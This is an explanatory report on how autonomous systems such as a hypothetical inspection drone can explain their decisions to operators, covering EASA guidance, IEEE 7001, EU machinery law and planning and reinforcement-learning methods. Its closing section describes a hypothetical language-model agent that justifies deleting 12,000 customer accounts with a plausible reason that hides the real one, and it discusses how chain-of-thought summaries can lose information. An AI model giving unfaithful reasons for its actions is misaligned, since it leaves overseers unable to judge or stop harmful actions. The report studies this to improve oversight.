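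Suppose the manufacturer tested Drone 3's battery model down to 0°C, and the air temperature is now −8°C. The prediction of 3% may be much too high or much too low. A warning helps only if the operator already knows how to respond, for instance by accepting any diversion to a closer site without further checks. EASA acknowledges that an explanation reporting a malfunction will not increase trust in the system, but an operator who was about to rely on a bad prediction should trust it less.

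#### Before, during and after an action

Some explanation can take place before the operation starts. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" when end users learn in training how a system works and later use that knowledge to infer its reasons themselves. Knowing Drone 3's 10% minimum is an example.

During the operation, EASA's advice depends on what the action will affect:

- Information should come before an action that affects the conduct of the operation. EASA's example is a system that can lower an aircraft's undercarriage. The crew should be informed first, so that they can acknowledge the action or not, because the lowered wheels change how the aircraft performs. Advance notice also avoids startling them.
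- Strategic information, about decisions with a long-term effect, should come during the decision or action. The more short-term and tactical the information is, the more it belongs before the action.
- An explanation can come afterwards if the situation was time-critical, if the end user asks for it, or if its purpose is to update the end user's situation awareness and reinforce trust. The company can also schedule it for later "for any justified reason", which leaves a great deal to the company's judgement.

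Drone 3's diversion belongs in the first group because it changes the flight within seconds. But EASA uses the word "information" for that group, and a notice that the wheels are about to come down would satisfy the undercarriage example. The advice supports telling the operator about the diversion in advance more clearly than it supports giving a reason in advance.

#### When there is no time for reasons

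EASA sees no need for the end user to get a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation, and no benefit to them from one. Its passage on timing gives no reason, but its guidance on abstraction suggests one. Processing an explanation takes mental effort, and in a critical situation a detailed explanation can make the interaction between person and system less efficient. An explanation the end user can't absorb has no value. For example, a pilot told to climb to avoid another aircraft should climb, and can find out later how the system calculated the risk.

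The same guidance on abstraction also recommends concise explanations in more time-critical situations. This seems to conflict with giving none, but the two positions are compatible if they apply to different decisions. The system can give its reason later when the operator should nearly always comply. But if the operator is there to judge the action and possibly stop it, withholding the reason leaves them with nothing to judge it by, and the explanation would fail EASA's own test of relevance.

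A manufacturer could still call any 20-second window time-critical and give no reasons until after landing. EASA's objective on cross-checks, HF-04, discourages this. Under its guidance for Level 2A systems, feedback should give the end user an opportunity to double-check or veto any decision or action, and the time for intervention should suit the amount of information and how critical the action is. A message that takes 10 seconds to read would therefore be unsuitable for an operator who has 6 seconds to read it, however good its content. Experiments with operators would have to show which kinds of message people can use under such pressure.

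#### How the need changes with the AI level

EASA expects the need for explanation to depend on how authority is divided between the person and the system.

| AI level | What the system does | What the end user needs during operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves what the person perceives | Nothing beyond existing rules on interfaces |
| 1B | Helps the person choose, for example between diversion options | Explanations that support the person's decision |
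| 2A | Carries out tasks under a fixed division of work | Explanations for cooperating, and feedback on decisions and actions |
| 2B | Shares goals and strategies with the person | Explanations for negotiating and arguing towards a common goal |
| 3A | Acts independently, with the person able to override | Enough explanation or information to override when needed |
| 3B | Acts with no end user | None |

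Designers of large aeroplanes must already follow flight-deck certification rules meant to prevent crew errors and help crews manage those that occur. EASA found no equivalent requirements for the design of air traffic control equipment, so new rules on explanation would change more for controllers than for pilots.

Drone 3 is hard to classify. Its operator can veto each diversion, which resembles Level 2A, but EASA's example of Level 3A is a person on the ground managing several drones. Issue 02 describes the needs of Level 3A in one table row and leaves detailed guidance for later. Its objectives formally cover systems only up to Level 2B, so an operator with four largely independent drones falls just outside them.

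### From guidance to aviation rules

EASA's rulemaking task on AI, RMT.0742, builds directly on Issue 02, according to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The task's first product was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 in November 2025. EASA presents the notice as aviation's response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 14 on human oversight. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI but does not yet connect them to the rules for particular kinds of aviation. A second proposal will do that. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

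Neither step has produced a binding duty to explain anything to an operator. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. The more independent systems may not be approved until much later. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says EASA expects Levels 2 and 3A in 2035 or later.

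The proposal keeps Issue 02's focus on Levels 1 and 2. It also keeps operational explainability, which EASA told Halldale is key, along with human-centred design, to ensuring that operators understand a system's limitations and can safely intervene. The agency also intends to limit how critical the first approved systems may be and to prohibit safety-related systems from learning in operation. Companies would train their models offline and introduce updates through a controlled process. This should make latent explainability more dependable, because what an operator learned about the system in training stays true until the next documented update.

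*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller's slides from November 2025, shows the agency moving overreliance from its ethics objectives to human factors, and a point on people's interaction with AI to explainability. Treating overreliance as a human factors problem makes sense for an operator's screen, because the screen's designers decide how strongly a message encourages the operator to accept a diversion.

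The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical contexts. It also considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. Drone 3 would fail this standard whatever its message said, because a drone that diverts unless someone stops it already has operational authority.

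In June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which comes closer to the drone operator's case. EASA (2026) says it extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, whose end user may be remote or absent. Comments were due by 12 August, and in September EASA (2026) still called it a proposed issue in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities.

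A personal blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarises its opening chapters. According to this summary, the proposal keeps the division between operational and development explainability and adds two forms of oversight for Level 3:

- In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. The alert then has to supply most of the operator's situation awareness, because the operator may not have been watching. A drone that fails to notice its own problem will not explain it either.
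- In delegated oversight, a separate system takes the place of the watchful person. No operator is left to receive a live explanation, so the record for investigators becomes more important.

The EASA conference paper adds that authorities could ask any company whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Two drones diverting at once would be an abnormal case for the electricity company.

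### IEEE 7001 and its levels

The IEEE standard takes a different approach. Where EASA describes qualities that a company should work towards, the IEEE working group defined features that a system either has or lacks. The published standard is IEEE 7001-2021. Winfield and colleagues set out the levels in the 2021 draft, P7001, which has a scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups, including users and accident investigators. These are the levels for robots, in shortened form:

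| Level | For end users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recorder that captures the situation around the robot |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
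| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets the lower levels. The users' levels are not cumulative, so a designer could provide the "what if" function without the "why" function or even the manual. The levels in the published edition may differ from these.

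A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a suitable manual alone would make a drone compliant. Winfield and colleagues warn that calling a system compliant without giving its level for each group would be misleading. They recommend choosing the levels through an ethical risk assessment, with higher levels for safety-critical systems.

One worked example is an invented cleaning robot for hospitals. Its users get a manual and an online visual guide, but its makers decide against levels 3 and 4 because lights and sounds can indicate the robot's few behaviours. This seems reasonable for a cleaning robot, but a drone with several possible landing sites has more to explain, and its lights would not show why it had rejected one.

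The "why" function also falls short for anyone with a veto, because the draft defines it as explaining the robot's previous action. The operator of Drone 3 wants to ask about an action that hasn't happened yet. A lenient tester could count the announcement of the diversion as the previous action, but a function that answered only after landing would also meet the definition. The summary of the levels sets no limit on how long the answer may take.

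Level 4 may be more useful to an operator, both for practice before take-off and during the 20 seconds. In those 20 seconds, the most valuable question might be "what would you do if I vetoed this?", because the answer describes the consequences of a veto.

The draft's definition of transparency requires honesty, so faithfulness matters more in it than its list of features suggests. The working group also discussed whether to ask for raw information or for explanations, since an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce bias or error. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanation features made people overconfident in a model. But the test for each level is only whether the feature is demonstrably present, so a "why" function that always gives wind as the cause would pass even when that is false.

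Trained operators don't fit neatly into the draft's groups. The draft classes end users and the general public as non-experts, and certifiers, investigators and lawyers as experts. Drone 3's operator is an end user but knows far more than the owner of a care robot. EASA's guidance handles this better because it makes expertise one of the factors that determine how much detail to give.

### The Machinery Regulation

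Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 sets safety rules for machinery sold in the EU, and its Annex III contains the health and safety requirements that manufacturers must meet. The annex's section on ergonomics includes a provision on machines with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine should communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, such as what it is going to do and why.

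This is closer to an express duty to provide live explanations than anything in the AI Act. The word "planned" means the information must come before the action, and "why" means it must include a reason. A mobile robot in a warehouse might display "stopping: forklift approaching from the left" before it brakes, so the worker behind it has time to stop too.

However, the provision does not set a minimum warning time. It mentions the reason for an action only as an example of what a machine might communicate, so a manufacturer could argue that a simple machine need only signal its next movement clearly. It requires the message to be comprehensible but does not say that it must be faithful.

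The term "self-evolving" is also hard to apply. It could cover only machines that continue to change during use, or it could include any machine whose behaviour came from training at the factory, even if the model no longer changes. The narrower reading would exclude many learned systems whose operators need explanations just as much. It would also apply to almost none of the aviation systems that EASA has in mind, because the agency intends to prohibit learning in operation.

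The Digital Omnibus on AI affects the Machinery Regulation as well as the AI Act. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the title lists the Machinery Regulation among the laws to be amended. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. Manufacturers preparing for January 2027 should work from the amended regulation, because the 2023 wording alone may no longer cover all their duties.

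### Drone 3 under the three tests

We can apply the tests to Drone 3 as an exercise, whether or not each document would legally cover it. Suppose the manufacturer is considering four designs, all of which come with a good manual and announce the diversion 20 seconds in advance.

| Design | EASA's objectives | IEEE draft, end users | Machinery Regulation's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement only | Timely, but gives little basis for judging the diversion (EXP-12) | Level 1 | Communicates what, but not why |
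| Announcement with the real reason and the predicted charge at both sites | Good on relevance; good on timeliness if operators can read it in time | Level 1 | Communicates what and why |
| Announcement with a "why?" button that takes 15 seconds to answer | Offers an explanation on request (EXP-16), but too late to use (EXP-15) | Levels 1 and 3 | Communicates what, and why only on request |
| Announcement that gives wind as the reason, when the cause was low charge | Fails on validity (EXP-17), though EASA suggests no way to detect this | Level 1, but the message falls short of the draft's definition of transparency | Appears to pass, if the message is comprehensible |

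The second design serves the operator best, yet it ranks no higher than the bare announcement on the IEEE scale. Level 3 requires a function that the user activates, so giving the reason automatically does not count towards it. The slow button meets the requirement, even though the operator needs 8 seconds to notice the message and switch attention, and then has no chance of reading the answer before the drone commits. An electricity company that put "IEEE level 3" in its purchase contract could therefore end up with the worse design. It would do better to specify the content of the message and a deadline, and to ask for trials in which operators have all four drones in the air.

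None of the designs states what will happen after a veto. The second comes closest, because an operator can infer from "3% at site A" that continuing would be dangerous. A level 4 function could provide this information on request, but asking and waiting for the reply would use up most of the 6 seconds available for reading. The manufacturer could instead add a few words to the announcement, such as "if vetoed: continues to A, may not arrive".

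## How can planning and learning agents explain what they are doing?

The most useful of the four designs for Drone 3 gives the operator the real reason for the diversion and the predicted charge at both sites. How easily software can provide this depends on how the drone chooses its actions. A planner compares possible futures before it acts, so its software can report that comparison. An agent that follows hand-written rules can record which rule it applied. An agent that learned by trial and error may contain only a network that turns sensor readings into actions, so its developers have to build reasons in during training or reconstruct them later.

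### Planners

A planner works from a model of its task, which lists the available actions and each action's preconditions (what must be true before it), effects (what it changes) and cost. The planner searches for a low-cost sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal.

#### Re-planning with the operator's alternative

People who look at a plan mostly want to know why it differs from the one they expected. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions. All but 11 were "why" questions, and about 90% involved a comparison, such as why the plan used one action rather than another.

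Their method answers such a contrastive question by trying out the alternative:

1. The user picks a type of question, such as "Why is action A in the plan, rather than not?", and fills in the action.
2. The software turns the question into a constraint, here that the plan must not contain A, and adds it to the model.
3. The same planner solves the constrained problem.
4. A separate program checks the new plan against the original model.
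5. The screen shows both plans side by side, with their costs, and highlights the differences.

The user can then add another constraint and repeat the process. In one example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry are moving pallets, and a user asks why Tom sets up a shelf so early. To answer, the planner produces a new plan in which Tom waits at least eight minutes longer. Tom then gets in Jerry's way, and the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes later.

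For Drone 3, the question "why not site A?" becomes a constraint that the drone must land at site A. The method only adds constraints, so if the drone's model forbids arriving with less than 10% charge, the planner will find no plan that lands at A, and the operator will learn only that there isn't one. To show that the drone would reach A with 3% charge, the designer has to relax the 10% rule for the comparison.

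Krarup and colleagues timed re-planning on 840 randomly generated questions about standard planning problems. For each problem they plotted, the median re-plan took less than 4 seconds longer than the original plan, though the slowest took 117 seconds longer. The planner failed to answer 86 questions in the time allowed, which was three minutes for most problems. Of these failures, 30 came from the 120 questions about why an action was in the plan rather than left out. People asked this type of question most often in the earlier study (75 of 168 questions). Removing an action can make a problem much harder or even impossible, but a timeout doesn't prove that no alternative exists, so a screen that reported "no alternative" after a timeout would mislead the operator.

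These times add to the original planning time, so the method suits Drone 3 only if its planner is fast. The software should also try the most likely alternatives before it announces the diversion.

The comparison shows what the alternative would lead to according to the planner's model. It doesn't describe how the planner searched or expose errors in the model, but it can show that a plan is poor. Many of the re-plans for harder problems were better than the originals, because planners often stop at a plan that is good enough. An operator with a few minutes to spare could therefore improve a plan just by questioning it.

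#### Model reconciliation

Re-planning works best when the operator and the planner understand the task in much the same way. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) consider the case where they don't, and treat an explanation as a correction to the person's understanding. Their example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. To someone who doesn't know this, tucking in the arm looks like a wasted step. The shortest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm.

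Formally, the robot has a model Mᴿ and the person has a different model Mᴴ. The robot's plan π* is the cheapest one in Mᴿ but may look too expensive, or even impossible, in Mᴴ. A complete explanation is a set of changes to Mᴴ, each consistent with Mᴿ, that produces a corrected model M̂ in which

C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂)

Here C(π*, M̂) is the cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model, and C*(M̂) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The software searches for the smallest such set of corrections by starting from the person's model and trying single corrections, then combinations, until the robot's plan has the lowest cost.

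Suppose Drone 3's operator doesn't know about a headwind and so expects the drone to reach site A with 12% charge. Continuing therefore looks like the best plan to them. They may also be wrong about the size of site B and the camera the drone is carrying, but learning about the headwind is enough to make the diversion look right. The message can mention just the headwind, which helps when the operator has time for only 24 words.

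A correction this short can fail later. Someone who has learned that Fetch must tuck in its arm may then find out that it must also crouch before moving. They will expect a separate crouching step, because nobody told them that tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues define a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever else the person learns about the robot. On four block-stacking problems, it took 5 to 18 minutes to compute, compared with 12 seconds to about 2 minutes for the shortest explanation.

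The search slows sharply as the differences between the two models increase. On another set of block-stacking problems, finding the shortest explanation took 2 to 19 seconds when the models differed in three places, and 48 seconds to almost two hours when they differed in ten. A manufacturer could avoid most of this delay by working out corrections for common misunderstandings before the flight.

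The harder problem, which faster computers won't solve, is that the software needs to know the operator's model of the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that it does. A designer could base that model on what operators learn in training, but an operator who has spent the last five minutes on Drone 1 may have an outdated picture of Drone 3 that no training record shows. The method also treats the robot's model as correct. If Drone 3's battery sensor is faulty, the smallest correction will push an operator who was right towards the drone's mistake. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for the operator to dispute a correction, though that takes time. They also warn that software could deceive people if it is free to offer corrections that contradict the robot's own model.

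*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning for work with people, still defines an explanation as an update that makes the robot's best plan the best one in the person's model too. A planner can also choose plans that need less explaining. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) describes one that accepts a less efficient plan in return for a shorter explanation. Drone 3 could divert to a site that its operators use every day, even if a less familiar one would save 2% of its charge. An operator with 20 seconds to decide might benefit more from a familiar site than from a better explanation of an unfamiliar one.

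### Goal-based agents

Some agents select from plans that engineers wrote in advance. A common design is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which uses data structures to store beliefs (facts about the world), desires (goals) and intentions (the plans it is currently carrying out). For example, Drone 3 might have a rule to divert to the nearest suitable site if the goal is to land safely and the predicted charge at the planned site is below 10%.

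*The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes software that answers "why?" questions from a log of the program's run. The log records events such as a new belief, a new goal, or the choice of a plan or an action. When a user asks about an action, the software searches back through the log for the plan that contained it, the condition that allowed that plan, and the event that triggered it. It stops there unless the user clicks to go further back. A dictionary written for each application translates the program's terms into ordinary language.

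The explanation for Drone 3 would be that it diverted because it had selected the plan "land at nearest site", which it selected because the predicted charge at site A was below 10%. The log records the rule that actually ran, so this reason is faithful, while a reconstruction may not be. But if the operator asks why the program holds a belief that came from a sensor, the only answer is that the program perceived it. A wrong battery reading would appear in the explanation as a fact, and if a learned model produced the 3% figure, the log would not show how.

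Recording the program's full state at every step would slow it down. Koeman and colleagues reuse an earlier technique that stores only the key changes, from which software can reconstruct the state at any point. They tried the method on a prototype similar to Drone 3, an unmanned aircraft that inspects oil rigs and wind farms. The aircraft chooses a path between a rig's legs according to the wind and the acceptable risk. The aircraft program's developers thought the explanations would be useful to its intended users, experts in flying drones and inspecting offshore structures, but those users had not yet evaluated them.

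The prototype could not answer "why not?" questions. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, adds this ability by treating the agent's options as a tree in which goals branch into alternative methods and methods into steps. A full answer to "why X?" lists the goals that X serves, the conditions that made X possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and the agent's ranking of the remaining options. An answer to "why X instead of F?" includes only what helps explain the choice between them.

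In Winikoff's example, an office agent fetches its own staff card on the way to getting coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, one of which is that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of her office. If someone asks why the agent didn't borrow another person's card, the answer includes only two parts. The agent's own card was available, and it ranks using that card above borrowing one. Winikoff tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated trees and found that the typical answer to this kind of question stopped getting longer once the full explanation had more than ten parts. Explanations on an operator's screen need to stay short in this way, though Winikoff's 104 participants showed no clear benefit from having explanations at all.

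A short answer also has to address the alternative the person has in mind. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot explained why it had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, and so left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. People often don't state the alternative. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), a dataset of questions people would ask robots, only 28% of "why" questions included an explicit contrast. When the alternative is missing, Winikoff's method keeps every reason relevant to at least one plausible alternative, which makes the answer longer again. Drone 3's designer could reasonably assume that the operator means site A, since the drone was on its way there.

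Questions about what a robot can do were the second largest category in that dataset. An operator can't find out from a log whether Drone 3 could reach a third site if the program never considered sending it there, but a planner could work it out.

### Agents that learn by reinforcement

In reinforcement learning, an agent practises a task many times, usually in simulation, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more points, called rewards. The result is a policy, usually a neural network, that gives an action for each state. Many agents also learn a Q-value for each action, which is the total future reward they can expect if they take that action now and follow the policy afterwards. Such an agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, but that total doesn't show which rewards contributed to it.

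#### Reward decomposition

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, divide the reward into named types and have the agent learn a separate Q-value for each. The agent still chooses by the total. Suppose Drone 3's designer uses three types: mission (the value of finishing the inspection), energy, and ground risk (possible harm to people and property below). With invented scores, the choice might look like this:

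| | Mission | Energy | Ground risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | +6 | −5 | −4 | −3 |
| Divert | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Divert minus continue | −5 | +4 | +3 | +2 |

The drone diverts because −1 is higher than −3. The bottom row is what Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation. An operator could read three numbers, but some agents have many more types of reward. OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2 had over ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, whose main part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together:

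Σ Δc > d, summed over the types c in the set

Here Δc is the difference for reward type c, and d is the total size of the negative differences, which is 5 in this case. Neither energy (4) nor ground risk (3) exceeds d alone, but together they add up to 7, so the explanation has to name both. To find the set, the software adds advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds d, which takes almost no time.

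The definition also picks out the disadvantages that make every one of those advantages necessary. Without its smallest member, the set is worth 7 − 3 = 4. The mission loss of 5 is larger than that, so it belongs in the explanation too. The operator could read:

> Diverting to site B. This costs inspection time but saves energy and lowers ground risk. Neither benefit alone would justify it.

That explanation is 21 words long, and the operator can tell from its last sentence what to check. If they can see that nobody is near site A or on the way there, the ground risk is the same for both options. The remaining advantage is then 4 against a loss of 5, so continuing would be better by one point. The operator would not have learned this from an explanation that named only energy, the larger benefit.

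The scores don't show what produced them. The operator can't compare "+4 on energy" with a battery gauge, and the energy score could rest on a bad prediction. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward-based explanations need further steps before people can act on them. For Drone 3, the obvious step is to add the predicted charge at each site. The survey also notes that designers divide the reward before learning starts, so a manufacturer can't simply add this method to a finished agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers often combine the method with other kinds of explanation.

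The accuracy of the scores depends on the method used to learn them. One earlier method trains the Q-value for each reward type as if the agent would pursue only that reward. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stood right below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall. Its separate Q-values showed the cause. The value for gold was learned as if the agent would go and fetch some gold, and the value for treasure as if it would go to the chest, so their sum counted both rewards at once.

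Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by updating every Q-value on the assumption that the agent will take the action with the best total. They prove that this leads to the best possible policy and to correct values for each type, if the problem is small enough to store every value in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but a network trained this way learned to land a simulated spacecraft reliably. Its explanations also showed that bonus points meant to speed up learning governed nearly all its choices, while the penalty for crashing had hardly any influence.

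#### Causal models

A causal model links the quantities in an agent's world with arrows. For Drone 3, a headwind raises energy use, which lowers the charge on arrival, which makes a forced landing more likely. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) attaches the agent's actions to arrows like these and learns the equations behind them while the agent trains. The software answers "why divert?" by following the arrows from the action to the reward. It answers "why not continue?" by working through the equations for both actions and reporting where the results differ. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, reports that this method added little training time on six standard tasks.

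Unlike scores, this kind of answer helps the operator predict what will happen next, but an expert has to supply the arrows. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) presents a method that learns them from data and can handle actions on a continuous scale, such as choosing a speed. Someone still has to divide the environment into suitable variables.

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) uses recordings of a trained agent. For each pair of quantities, the software estimates how a change in one affects the other, while controlling for the rest. Building the complete graph of these effects took 0.1 to 0.5 seconds on four simulated tasks with 4 to 14 quantities, compared with 0.8 to 23 seconds for two older methods. The software can reuse the estimates to draw a graph for a single moment.

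Zhang and colleagues tested these graphs by using them to predict the agent's next action, and the predictions were right 86% to 91% of the time. The test left out moments when the graph had no arrow leading to the action. They say the graphs describe the agent's behaviour but do not recover its internal reasoning. Experts have to choose which quantities to include, and the estimates assume that they have left out nothing important. If they leave out air temperature for Drone 3, the graph may show wind as the cause of battery drain that was due to the cold.

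#### Surrogate trees and policy summaries

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the agent. Developers run the agent many times, record its states and actions, and fit a decision tree to the record. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, VIPER, which turns a whole policy into a readable tree. During a flight, the software only has to follow one path through the tree, which is fast enough for any operator's screen. For example, the path might show that the charge at site A is below 10% and site B is within reach, so the agent should divert.

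The review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) cites work by Vilde Gjærum and colleagues on trees for explaining robots in real time, including an agent that docks a vessel. Each branch of their linear model trees ends in a simple formula, which suits robots that control continuous quantities such as thrust.

In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, decision trees predicted the agent's action correctly 80% to 94% of the time. They did better than the causal graphs on the simplest task and worse on the other three. Such averages can make a surrogate look good even if it fails on rare decisions. Suppose Drone 3 decides every second whether to divert, and diverts in 1% of the recorded decisions. A "tree" that always answered "continue" would be right 99% of the time but could never explain a diversion. The electricity company should ask how often the tree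 is right about the decisions its operators can veto. The manufacturer can also have the software compare the tree's answer with the drone's real action during the flight, and withhold the explanation when they differ. This check would still miss cases where the tree predicts the right action for the wrong reason.

A policy summary shows how an agent behaves in general. Rachum and colleagues describe HIGHLIGHTS, which produces short video clips of a policy's most important moments. It measures importance by the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions, so it tends to select moments when a mistake would matter most. The clips are made and watched before the flight. An operator who had watched ten diversions in training would probably recognise the eleventh, but the clips can't explain why the agent diverted or show a situation that never came up in the recorded flights.

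### Intent, confidence and unfamiliar conditions

Some displays help the operator without giving any reason for a decision.

An intent display shows what the agent will do next, for example as a line on the map from Drone 3 to site B with a countdown beside it. A planner already has a sequence of future actions, so drawing the line is easy. A learned policy usually gives only the next action. To draw a route, the software has to simulate the flight and query the policy at each step, and errors build up along the way. The designer should end the line at the distance where tests show the simulation is no longer reliable.

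A confidence display shows how uncertain a prediction is. A common way to estimate this is to train several models on different samples of the data and measure how much their predictions differ. If they predict that Drone 3's charge at site A will be between 1% and 5%, the whole range is below the 10% minimum, so the battery estimate clearly supports the diversion. If the range is 1% to 13%, the charge could be above the minimum, so the operator has a reason to look more closely. The ranges also need to be checked against real flights. A 90% range should contain the true charge about nine times in ten. A large gap between two Q-values can't replace these ranges, because it shows only that one action scores much higher than the other, and both scores may be wrong.

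An out-of-range display gives the warning that EASA wants when conditions leave the tested range. If a battery model was tested only down to 0°C, the software can detect that an air temperature of −8°C is out of range by comparing the two numbers. Unusual combinations are harder to detect. Strong wind and a heavy camera may each be within the tested range even though no test included both, so the software has to measure how far the whole situation is from the nearest examples. Operators need this check as well as the confidence display, because models trained on the same mild-weather flights can agree closely at −8°C and all be wrong.

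All three displays can run quickly, at least with small models. The operator still has to work out whether the diversion makes sense, but the displays show when to distrust a stated reason. At −8°C, a surrogate tree fitted to summer flights is no more reliable than the battery model.

### Building explanations in or adding them later

The manufacturer of Drone 3 can design the agent so that its explanations come from its own decision process, or leave the agent unchanged and add a surrogate model to explain its decisions.

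| Approach | Source of the reason | Effect on the agent | Main way to mislead the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-planning | The planner and model that chose the action | Extra planning time | The model is wrong, or the search runs out of time |
| Log of a goal-based agent | The rule that ran | Some logging; behaviour limited to what engineers wrote | A faulty reading appears as a fact |
| Reward decomposition | The Q-values that selected the action | Needs its own training method | The Q-values are wrong, or the reward types are too broad |
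| Surrogate tree or graph | A second model fitted to the agent's behaviour | None | The surrogate reaches the same action for a different reason |

The evidence is mixed on whether agents with built-in explanations perform worse, which is a common argument for using surrogates instead. Schnurr made a similar argument about interpretable models in general. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that splitting up the reward need not reduce performance on small problems, and their neural networks learned the best policy in the grid world. But the agent that kept hitting the wall shows that splitting up the reward badly can ruin both performance and the explanations.

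Hand-written rules have a clearer drawback, since engineers must foresee every situation. A manufacturer could also discard the network and let the surrogate tree control the drone, so that explanations taken from the tree would be faithful to how the drone decides. A tree that matches the network's actions 80% of the time would fly the drone differently, but some of its choices in the other 20% might be equally good. The manufacturer would need test flights to measure how much performance the drone would lose.

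Surrogate models don't affect the agent's performance, but their explanations may not reflect how it actually makes decisions. For Drone 3, that risk is probably worse than a small loss of performance, because a slightly inefficient route wastes some charge, while a false reason can lead an operator to veto a diversion that the drone needs.

The manufacturer may be able to use different approaches for different parts of the drone. Koeman and colleagues have in mind systems in which a goal-based agent makes only the high-level decisions. On Drone 3, rules or a planner could choose landing sites while a learned policy kept the aircraft steady in the wind. The operator can veto a change of site but not each rotor adjustment, so the decisions that most need explaining would come from the rules or planner, which are easier to explain than a learned policy.

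### Use in the field

Few reports describe operators using these methods at work. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of explanation systems in use, which found that the main users were engineers debugging models. The test they proposed in August 2026 is also about debugging. A language-model coding agent would use an explanation method to try to repair a deliberately broken learning agent, and the score would be how well the repaired agent performs. They have published the design but no results yet. Even a good score would not show whether the method helps someone who has 20 seconds to use a veto.

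Krarup and colleagues describe one industrial case, the use of planning software to automate drilling. During early development, people mostly asked general questions to check that the planner's model was correct. Once they understood and trusted the model, they were more likely to ask why a plan contained a particular action or what the alternatives were. An electricity company that buys Drone 3 might see the same change. It could answer most of the general questions in training, before any operator has to decide on a diversion.

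## Do language-model agents report their real reasons?

A language-model agent can immediately answer any "why?" question in fluent prose. A planner or rule-based agent needs special software to do that, but its answer comes from comparing plans or from a log of the rule that ran. A language model produces its answer the way it produces all its text, by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece, which doesn't guarantee that the answer matches what caused the action.

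Suppose an engineer asks an agent to free up disk space on a live database and watches it work. The agent proposes deleting 12,000 customer accounts, saying that nobody has logged in to them for six months. The engineer checks a few login dates, finds that they match, and approves. But the agent actually picked these accounts because a comment in an old file describes account numbers starting with 9 as test data. The company began giving those numbers to real customers last year. The engineer knows this and would have stopped the deletion if they had seen the comment on the screen.

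### Four places to look for the reason

| Source | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The model writes it as reasoning before it acts | It can leave out what tipped the decision |
| Summary of the chain of thought | Usually another model shortens the reasoning for the screen | It can drop the one sentence that mattered |
| Explanation on request | The model writes it when someone asks | It can be a plausible guess |
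| Log of tool calls | The surrounding software records each command and its result | It gives no reasons |

Of the four, only the chain of thought can influence the action it explains, because the model's earlier text is part of the input for what it generates next. The chain of thought is therefore more likely to be faithful than anything the model generates later.

Many users never see the model's full reasoning. OpenAI has shown summaries instead since it released its first reasoning model in 2024, and Google made a similar change in AI Studio, its site for developers. In *Massive Regression*, a post on Google's developer forum, one user complained that the full reasoning had let them spot and correct the model's misinterpretations, and that with only summaries they had to guess. Each step between the decision and the screen can lose information. If the reasoning mentions the old comment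 half the time, and the summary keeps the mention in half of those cases, the engineer sees it one time in four.

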